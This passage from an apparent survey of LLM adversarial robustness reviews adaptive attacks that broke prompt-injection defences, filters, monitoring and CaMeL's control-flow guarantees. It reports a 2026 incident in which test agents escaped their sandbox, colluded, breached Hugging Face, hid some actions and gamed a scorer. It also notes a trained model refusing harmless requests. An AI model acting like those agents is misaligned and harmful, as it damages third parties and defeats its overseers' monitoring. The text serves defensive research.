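Some of the protection carried over to real prompts. On Zephyr-7B, an automated jailbreak method that rewrites whole prompts succeeded on 40% of harmful requests after R2D2 training and on 10% after embedding training. A variant of embedding training stopped all three main text attacks on Phi-3-Mini, another small model. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the variant's training on a third model without the embedding attack, robustness did not improve, so the perturbations seem to be responsible for the protection.

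With the basic method, the prompt-rewriting attack still often succeeded on two of the five models. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the difference between 40% and 10% is 12 requests, and no model had more than about seven billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the first could serve as a proxy for the second. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that strong would produce with only four models.

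They also found that R2D2's apparent usefulness depended on how researchers tested it. Standard knowledge tests leave out chat formatting, while the safety tests include it. In chat format, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", because it had learned to react partly to the grammar of a request. The models trained on embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) treats the embeddings as the first of the model's internal states and uses embedding training as its baseline. A later implementation, described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), splits the model into a lower part $f_\theta$ and an upper part $g_\theta$, and perturbs what passes between them:

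$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\hat y\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss for producing a given answer. The attacker uses 16 steps of PGD on the embeddings and at three deeper layers to raise the loss for the refusal and lower it for the harmful answer.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains, for a simplified kind of language model, why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text attacks. Its theoretical bound on the harm from real prompts falls as the embedding radius used in training grows. In practice, a larger radius also makes the model less useful, and some of the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained were highly robust but useless.

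In this method, ε is a training setting, not a description of an attacker, and a developer has to choose it by attacking the finished model with real text. A report that a model withstands embedding changes of a given size is therefore no evidence about jailbreaks unless it also includes results from real text attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Text defences did badly in the most thorough test so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each one, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They used gradients, reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error to write better attacks) and a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most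 promising attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
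| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for injected instructions | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that a test on fixed attacks can reveal little about a defence. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign had reported 2%. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

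On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, algorithms such as PGD easily beat human attackers. This is why a fixed procedure like AutoAttack could become a standard for images, and why nothing comparable exists for language models.

"Taken together" matters here because a scenario counts as broken if any one of several hundred people breaks it. That describes a public chatbot better than an internal tool with 50 users. Nasr and colleagues also say that they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. A defence that makes an attack take a hundred times as much effort and one that does nothing could both appear in the table at 95%. The Go studies at least measured how much training an attack needed.

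None of the 12 defences was trained on bounded perturbations of embeddings or internal states, so the results don't show how well that method would work. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training worked on images only when the defender computed new attacks throughout training, and that the three trained defences in the table were trained on attacks from weaker or fixed methods. Training on embedding perturbations does compute new attacks throughout, but these attacks don't take the form a real attacker would use.

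### More training attacks, weaker agents

A natural response is to collect many more attacks and train on them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best defence. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks, kept every prompt injection that worked and trained agents on each tool's collection. They then attacked these agents with three new methods on 40 tasks from a different benchmark and recorded the result of the most damaging method.

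Against one small model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer's on 33%. Yet the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker's instructions on 19 of the 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

The study covered two models and two training methods. In reinforcement learning, the agent practises and gets a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. In imitation, it copies recorded good behaviour. The last column is for a third tool, which He and colleagues built.

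| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Reinforcement learning, tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Imitation, tasks hijacked | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Reinforcement learning, tasks hijacked | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
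| Imitation, tasks hijacked | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differ by only one or two tasks. Even a gap as large as 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust. The tasks weren't typical either, because the team picked 40 where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but weak evidence that more attacks make an agent less safe. The last column counts against the second claim, since the largest collection produced the most robust agents.

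He and his colleagues think variety makes the difference. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it earns its reward by reusing that trick everywhere with new wording. Both published tools try to encourage variety, but neither checks whether the attacks work in different ways. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool could satisfy its variety check with changes as trivial as capital letters.

To measure variety of method, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack works and reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. A second model then graded how well the list explained a new attack, giving a score $S$ between 0 and 1. Their own tool earns an extra reward of

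$$r=s\,(1-S),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. A successful attack that the list explains at 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that it explains at 0.2 earns 0.8. The list grows during training, so a new trick soon stops paying. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's techniques never explained a set of unseen attacks better than about 0.2, while those of the new tool reached about 0.6.

This fits what happened in Go, where KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training games but lost to slightly different ones. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the collections also differ in size and in how the tools sampled them. Training on equal numbers of attacks with different amounts of variety would be a cleaner test.

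An agent that does less is harder to hijack. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama-8B's success on ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%, so some of its resistance may just be inactivity. The same effect could explain part of the 19-to-11 gap, since the agent that did worse under attack also completed more ordinary tasks (61% against 55%).

### The best results so far

The complete PIPETTE method goes further than collecting varied attacks, and its results are among the most encouraging for a trained defence. Before each action, the agent checks whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether the action serves what the user asked for. Its training also deals with a weakness of ordinary rewards, which give the same zero to an agent that obeys the attacker and one that gives up halfway. PIPETTE scores every token the agent writes by how much likelier it is when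 the model has been told to ignore the planted text ($z^+$) than when it has been told to obey it ($z^-$):

$$r_{\text{token}}=\log\frac{\pi(\text{token}\mid z^+)}{\pi(\text{token}\mid z^-)}.$$

A token with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second scores log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes it more likely.

He and colleagues tested the finished agents with two automated searches that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task, using the agent's reactions as a guide. These are the results for the stronger search:

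| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 (SecOPD) | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not applicable | 37 of 40 (Instruction Hierarchy) | 4 of 40 |

GPT-OSS-20B's developer had already trained it with a defence called Instruction Hierarchy, so it has no undefended score. Its fall from 37 to 4 is impressive because the search plainly worked on the original model. Training also barely reduced performance on ordinary tasks. GPT-OSS-20B completed 49% of them afterwards, compared with 51% before, and Qwen3.6-27B completed 93%, compared with 94%. The Llama-8B result is weaker evidence, since the search seldom succeeded on that model even without a defence.

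Four successes in 40 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 24%. A larger concern is that the search may have been too weak. It adapted to each agent's behaviour, but its standard instructions took no account of how PIPETTE works, so it was not an adaptive attack in the sense that matters for the image defences. A small model with four billion parameters wrote the attacks, and no people took part.

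Meta-SecAlign lost 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%) to this search and 96% to the one that Nasr and colleagues ran. The two teams' set-ups differ, so the strength of the attack doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, PIPETTE's 10% is best read as a promising first score from the defence's own designers, to be revised once others have tried to break it.

### Filters and layered safeguards

Many developers rely less on the model's training than on safeguard classifiers, separate models that read what goes in or comes out and block anything suspicious. They are easy to add and don't require retraining the main model. On fixed prompt injections, they can look excellent. He and colleagues ran five such attacks on Qwen3-4B, and some of the same defences appear in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which used other models:

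| Defence | Hijacked by fixed attacks | User's task completed under attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | not reported |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | above 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 71% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 95% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | not tested |

PIGuard did better than the other filters, but 71% is still far above 3.3%. The filters also made the agents less useful, because they discard a whole email or web page when they flag it, including whatever the user needed from it. A stricter filter would make this worse. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like ordinary business text, which a filter can't block without also blocking a lot of harmless text.

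Adding more filters helps less when an attacker can see which attempts fail, because the attacker will search for text that every filter misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both, but only if their misses are independent, and this search makes them overlap. When Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, the adaptive attacks still succeeded. They still recommend filters as one part of a defence, since filters stop careless and unskilled attackers.

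Commercial systems combine such classifiers with other safeguards, and Rando and colleagues accept that this has clearly helped protect users from harmful content. But they object that companies keep the details secret, which prevents outsiders from designing attacks against the whole system. A low rate of known failures may therefore reflect the safeguards, the secrecy or both, and the secrecy stops helping once someone works out the design.

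Long public red-teaming, in which outsiders spend weeks or months trying to break a system, tests the system better than a list of recorded attacks because the attackers can learn as they go. How much a good result means depends on what the attackers knew. Participants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran had only limited information and feedback, but still produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting. The researchers now urge companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system before they start.

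## Finding the attacker's cheapest route

An attacker, like a tester who knows every defence in a system, looks for the easiest way past all of them. Deceiving the model is only one route to the attacker's goal. Robustness makes that route harder, but how much this helps depends on how hard the other routes are.

### The price of an attack

If an attacker can reach the goal by any of $k$ routes with prices $c_1,\dots,c_k$, the attack costs

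$$C=\min(c_1,\dots,c_k).$$

A comparison of routes has to count everything the attacker gives up, such as money, time and the risk of arrest, and it has to allow for failure. A route that costs 20 dollars a try and works one time in ten costs 200 dollars per success on average.

Suppose criminals want a company's AI agent, which pays invoices, to send money to their account. They can hide a prompt injection in an invoice, steal an employee's password or bribe an insider. All the prices in this table, in dollars, are invented:

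| Defender's measures | Prompt injection | Stolen password | Bribed insider | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Model 10 times harder to fool | 2,000 | 600 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Model 100 times harder to fool | 20,000 | 600 | 5,000 | 600 |
| Login keys, model 10 times harder to fool | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Login keys, model 100 times harder to fool | 20,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

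Making the model ten times harder to fool only triples the attacker's cost, because the criminals switch to stealing passwords. Making it another ten times harder to fool adds nothing. But once employees log in with physical keys, that second tenfold increase raises the cost from 2,000 to 5,000 dollars. If the fraud brings in 3,000 dollars, it becomes unprofitable only when the defender has both the physical keys and the second increase. A more robust model can therefore be worth nothing until the defender has blocked another route.

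The money and effort each route takes also depend on the attacker. A former contractor may still have a working password, and someone who trains models for a living can write an attack that others would have to buy. A defender needs separate estimates for each kind of attacker they take seriously.

The defender's list may also be incomplete. For example, a list of ways to alter a stop sign omits knocking it down. Adding a missing route can lower the minimum cost but never raise it, so the minimum calculated from a list is an upper bound on the attacker's true minimum, much as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

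### Repeated attempts

Attempts to fool a model are often so cheap that an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

A defender can reduce this chance without improving the filter, by making failure costly. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a 10% chance that the operator excludes the attacker. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.01, ends in exclusion with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. Trying again only postpones the outcome, so the chance of success before exclusion is

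$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.099}\approx 0.092.$$

This protection lasts only as long as excluded attackers stay out. With 25 fresh identities, such as new accounts, the chance of at least one success is back to

$$1-(1-0.092)^{25}\approx 0.91.$$

Exclusion therefore works mainly by adding to the attacker's costs. On average, the attacker needs 100 attempts for one success. The 99 failures lead to 9.9 exclusions, so the attacker uses 10.9 identities, counting the first. In general, let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $q$ the chance that a failure leads to exclusion, $a$ the cost of an attempt and $b$ the cost of an identity. The expected cost of one success is

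$$\frac{a}{s}+b\left(1+\frac{q(1-s)}{s}\right).$$

With invented prices of 5 cents an attempt and one dollar an account, a success costs about 16 dollars. Halving the share of attacks that the filter misses raises that cost to about 31 dollars. If each account instead needs a phone number that costs 30 dollars to replace, a success costs about 332 dollars with the original filter.

Strict exclusion also affects honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of their messages and the same rule applies, someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of losing their account (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

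Real attempts are rarely independent. If the filter always blocks a particular text, sending it 300 times achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula suggests, and one with a copy of the filter can practise on it without risking exclusion.

A benchmark's attack success rate may differ from the $s$ in this formula. *AgentDyn* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, includes attacks that its researchers adapted by hand to each scenario. These succeeded in 5.6% of test cases against GPT-5.1 and 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. But a 3% average could also mean that the attack always works in a few scenarios and never in the rest, so repeating it would not help. *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks currently lag behind defences, so its low rates may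 partly reflect a shortage of good attacks on recent models.

### The price of expertise

Some attacks are difficult mainly because few people know how to carry them out. For example, writing an adaptive attack on an image defence has usually required a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether AI agents could write one. It gave agents the code of 75 image defences and 1,000 pictures to alter within a standard L∞ bound. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its value on unaltered pictures.

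Of the 75 defences, 24 came from a self-study course that had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these, or 75%. The other 51 were real research code, and the same agent broke only 9 of them, or 17%, though the paper's abstract gives 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real code (11 of 51) but fewer of the exercises (13 of 24).

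Much of the difficulty came from the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the form the attack needed, and got gradients from 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Awkward code like this is a weak defence, since a patient person can work through it and a better coding agent probably can too.

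Even these agents cost only between 51 cents (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $3.74 (OpenAI's o1) per attempt on a defence. At 51 cents an attempt, breaking 9 defences in 51 attempts works out at about three dollars per broken defence, far less than a specialist would charge. An attacker who needs to break one particular defence can't rely on that average, because an agent that fails once on that defence's code may fail every time.

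All the models in this test are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. More recently, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents with white-box access to language models developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones. The agents mostly recombined known ideas.

By making expertise cheaper, AI can change which route an attacker takes. Phishers and malware authors have seldom needed gradients, because simpler methods worked. Suppose a simple trick costs 200 dollars and a gradient attack costs 2,000. If AI cuts the price of the gradient attack to 100 dollars, the attacker will switch to it. If AI instead halves both prices, the attacker will keep using the simple trick, and a defender who watches only for gradient attacks won't notice that attacking has become cheaper.

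### Agents that left the expected route

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took a route the testers had not expected. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a given weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

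METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

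According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got onto the public internet and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took full control of at least one production machine, obtained production credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

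None of this improved the agents' scores. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions online, although it also describes their efforts to understand the scorer.

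No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. This helps explain the route the agents took, since a route that might succeed is better than an intended route that can't.

A human employee would be very unlikely to break into another company to improve a test score, because they would risk dismissal and prosecution. A list of attack routes based on what people find worthwhile would therefore have left this one out. The agents faced no such penalties, though some refused to join in and called the attack unethical.

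METR also describes agents that joined experiments likely to spoil their own results, in order to produce information for the group. One agent's failed attempt could then help hundreds of others. The formula for repeated attempts doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each attempt is independent.

OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into paths that defenders may not see when they assess each weakness separately. Estimating the effort needed to exploit each weakness is therefore not enough to find the attacker's easiest route. A system with 20 known weaknesses has 6,840 possible sequences of three different ones (20 × 19 × 18). Most will lead nowhere, but a large group of agents can test many of them.

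The two accounts agree on the main events, but they aren't fully independent, since METR worked from records that OpenAI supplied. METR's investigators spent six days at the company, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report marks every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

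The incident is also weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 700 joined the attack. In OpenAI's later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

### Patching and rapid response

OpenAI had closed one route shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had caused an outage, staff revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July.

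A patch can still be worthwhile, because it forces the attacker to pay for a new attack. Suppose an attack costs $D$ to develop and $u$ each time the attacker uses it, and works $n$ times before the defender stops it. The cost per success is

$$\frac{D}{n}+u.$$

If, for example, an attack costs 10,000 dollars to develop and 5 dollars per use, each success costs 1,005 dollars when the attack works ten times, but only 15 dollars when it works a thousand times. A defender that never changes is the worst case, because $n$ can keep growing. The attacker can also practise beforehand, as the adversaries in Go did using a large amount of computing.

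By the same formula, patching alone may not keep up with cheaper expertise. If AI reduces the development cost to 100 dollars, an attack that works ten times costs 15 dollars per success. Patching after the first success raises this to at most 105 dollars. To restore the old cost of about 1,000 dollars, the defender would have to stop roughly nine in ten new attacks before they worked even once.

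Patching helps more if it fixes the cause of a weakness as well as blocking the particular attack. KataGo's training left the underlying weakness in place, so attackers could build a new adversary from earlier ones at a lower development cost $D$. If a defender blocks a whole family of attacks, the attacker has to spend the full $D$ again.

### Monitoring

Monitoring can stop an attack before it succeeds, and it works best against routes with many steps. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of noticing each step, a one-step attack escapes notice 80% of the time, but a ten-step attack does so only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An attacker who learns which steps raise an alarm can improve those odds by avoiding those steps.

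OpenAI has invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This monitoring was not running on the tests in July. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too favourable as a guide to future attacks, because OpenAI had used its findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. Detecting an incident that the monitor's designers have studied is much like withstanding an attack that a defence was trained on. An incident the designers had not seen would be a better test.

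The monitor also needs a reliable record of what the agents did. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the records its monitors and graders read. Both can be true if the agents altered one record and the monitors used another, so a defender should keep the monitor's copy where the agents can't alter it.

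In this case, the larger failure was in the response. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the right set of tests, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop them. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This delays some research, but staff don't have to understand the whole attack before they act.

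### Limits outside the model

Besides monitoring what an agent does, developers can restrict what it is able to do. Many try to set these limits in the prompt by telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, or ask a second model to judge each action. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that NVIDIA's security testers attacked a range of AI agents over six months and regularly talked their way past both kinds of control. NVIDIA recommends limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model decides, such as restricting who can use the agent, which files it can change and which network addresses it can contact.

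Network limits made the testers' work slower and less reliable, because they had to do everything through the agent and start again when it began to refuse requests. But the testers could still get some agents to reveal passwords and other credentials in the chat. Keeping credentials where the agent can't read them would have prevented this. NVIDIA doesn't report how often its attacks succeeded, and it makes one of the tools it recommends.

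Limits outside the model can fail too, since they are also software. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox designed to isolate them by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. As with filters, an extra control adds little if it fails in the same cases as the others. If three controls rely on one password, an attacker who steals it gets past all three.

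### CaMeL

A stronger approach is to design the system so that a certain kind of attack can't work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no emails, web pages or other untrusted material, and writes a short program to carry it out.
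2. When the program needs something from untrusted material, a second, quarantined model reads the material and extracts the value. This model can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before the program uses a tool, such as one that sends an email, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

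Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice in their inbox. The planning model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model may read this instruction, but it can't send email, and the program has no step that forwards anything.

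Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only actions that appear in a plan based on trusted information. Untrusted text can't add an action, however long or cleverly written it is. Like a certified radius, the guarantee holds however hard the attacker searches, but it doesn't require a limit on the size of the change.

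The attacker can still influence which parts of the plan the agent carries out. If the program pays invoices under $1,000 automatically and asks the user about larger ones, the attacker can send an invoice for $999. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and the guarantee allows it. The attacker can also change the values the program uses, for example by putting their own account number on the invoice. Preventing that requires a security policy that someone has to write and keep up to date, such as one that allows payments only to known suppliers.

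### When several agents work together

The guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

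The coordinating agent's planner never saw the planted text, but its program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted, yet the system as a whole followed the attacker's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

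They also prove more generally that giving every agent its own CaMeL protection can't guarantee the safety of a system with more than one agent. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to read from one of its tools and use the result in a request to another tool or agent. If the tool returns untrusted data and the request goes to another agent, that agent's plan depends on untrusted data.

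The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a written instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and data, which the planner can't see but its program can use. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the Slack example, the instruction would be only to send the supplied summary to Julie, and the summary itself would go in the data part.

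Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark with 949 attacks for each model and set-up. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
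| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average of 0.2% corresponds to about nine successful attacks, all using boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. But the zero scores are weaker evidence than the proof, because GPT-5.5 also scored zero without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model's score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attacks in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested.

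The protection makes the agents less useful, because the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If an email shows that the task needs an extra step, the program can't add one. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85.

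### What the guarantee assumes

The multi-agent guarantee assumes the agents form a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. It doesn't cover agents that talk to one another as equals or share a memory. Agents in the July incident did both, though an interpreter that limited each agent to a fixed plan would have given them much less opportunity to do either.

The proof also assumes that the interpreter correctly tracks where every value came from, but the current version can miss some indirect dependencies. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" if an email contains a certain word and leaves it at "no" otherwise. The variable now reveals whether the email contains that word, but the interpreter may still label it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, so the proof applies more fully to the design than to the software they tested.

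CaMeL also relies on the planning model to turn the user's request into a suitable program. It protects the planner from hostile text, but if the planner itself writes a harmful step, only the security policy can stop it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their experiments without security policies, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. Their tests therefore don't show how well the system prevents misuse of steps already in the plan.

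Finally, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. In the invoice example, a criminal with a stolen password can ask the agent to make the payment. CaMeL's guarantee would still hold, and a policy that limits payments to known suppliers would help only if the criminal couldn't change the list of suppliers.

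## Judging a defender that faces an open-ended agent

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover a criminal with a stolen password, and a certified radius doesn't cover a rotated photograph. Each guarantee holds for only some of the things an attacker can do, and an open-ended agent, which can search for new methods and routes, is the attacker most likely to try the rest. A defender can work out how far a result reaches by comparing three sets:

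- $B$ is the set of inputs that the robustness test allowed, such as an Lp ball.
- $A$ is the attacker's action space.
- $W$ is the set of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal.

The system is secure against this attacker if no available action achieves the goal, which means that $A\cap W$ is empty.

### What each result supports

Suppose a certificate proves that a model makes no errors in the ball $B$. The system is then secure if the attacker's whole action space lies inside the ball ($A\subseteq B$) and every winning action works by causing a model error. Any successful attack would have to cause an error inside $B$, and the certificate rules those out. The stop sign meets neither condition, because an attacker can use a sticker too large for the ball, or hide the sign with a bag without causing a model error.

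A defender can sometimes force the attacker to stay within the perturbation bound, but where the bound is easy to enforce, the defender hardly needs a robust classifier. For example, a website that keeps the original of every picture could reject any upload that differs from it by more than 8/255 in any pixel value. But it could also classify the original and ignore the altered copy.

Even inside the ball, robust accuracy gives less protection than a certificate for every picture, because an attacker who can choose the starting picture will look for one the model gets wrong.

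A model's error inside the bound $B$ matters only if it also lies in $A$ and $W$, meaning the attacker can make that change and gains by it. For example, an attacker can't type an altered embedding, and many lists of PDF features match no working file.

An attacker can cause other errors but has little reason to. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposed attack in which a driver alters a number plate slightly so that traffic cameras misread it. A misreading would only lead a person to check the photograph, so the driver would do better with a spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph. In another proposed attack, someone alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the picture with the payment would notice the mismatch, and ordinary forgery might go unnoticed for longer. Both judgements assume that a person checks the image, and the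 cheque error would be worth money if the bank stopped checking.

A failure outside the bound shows that one kind of defender can fail, but another model makes different errors and may withstand the same attack. How much one failure should lower confidence in another defender depends on how similar the two are and how researchers chose what to attack. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 text defences. If those 12 had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that more than about 78% of such defences would break too (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The researchers chose them, so that figure doesn't apply directly to a thirteenth. Still, anyone who believes their own defence is an exception should be able to point to an adaptive attack it survived.

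Even a tiny error rate may not protect a model from an attacker who can submit anything. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial data set, where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary test inputs wrong.

### Is robustness in the ball necessary?

Researchers often defend robustness to small perturbations as a minimum standard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues call it a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for robustness in the earlier version of their position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), and cite Gilmer and colleagues.

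The claim is true for any set $S$ that contains the ball $B$, because a model that withstands everything in $S$ must withstand everything in $B$.

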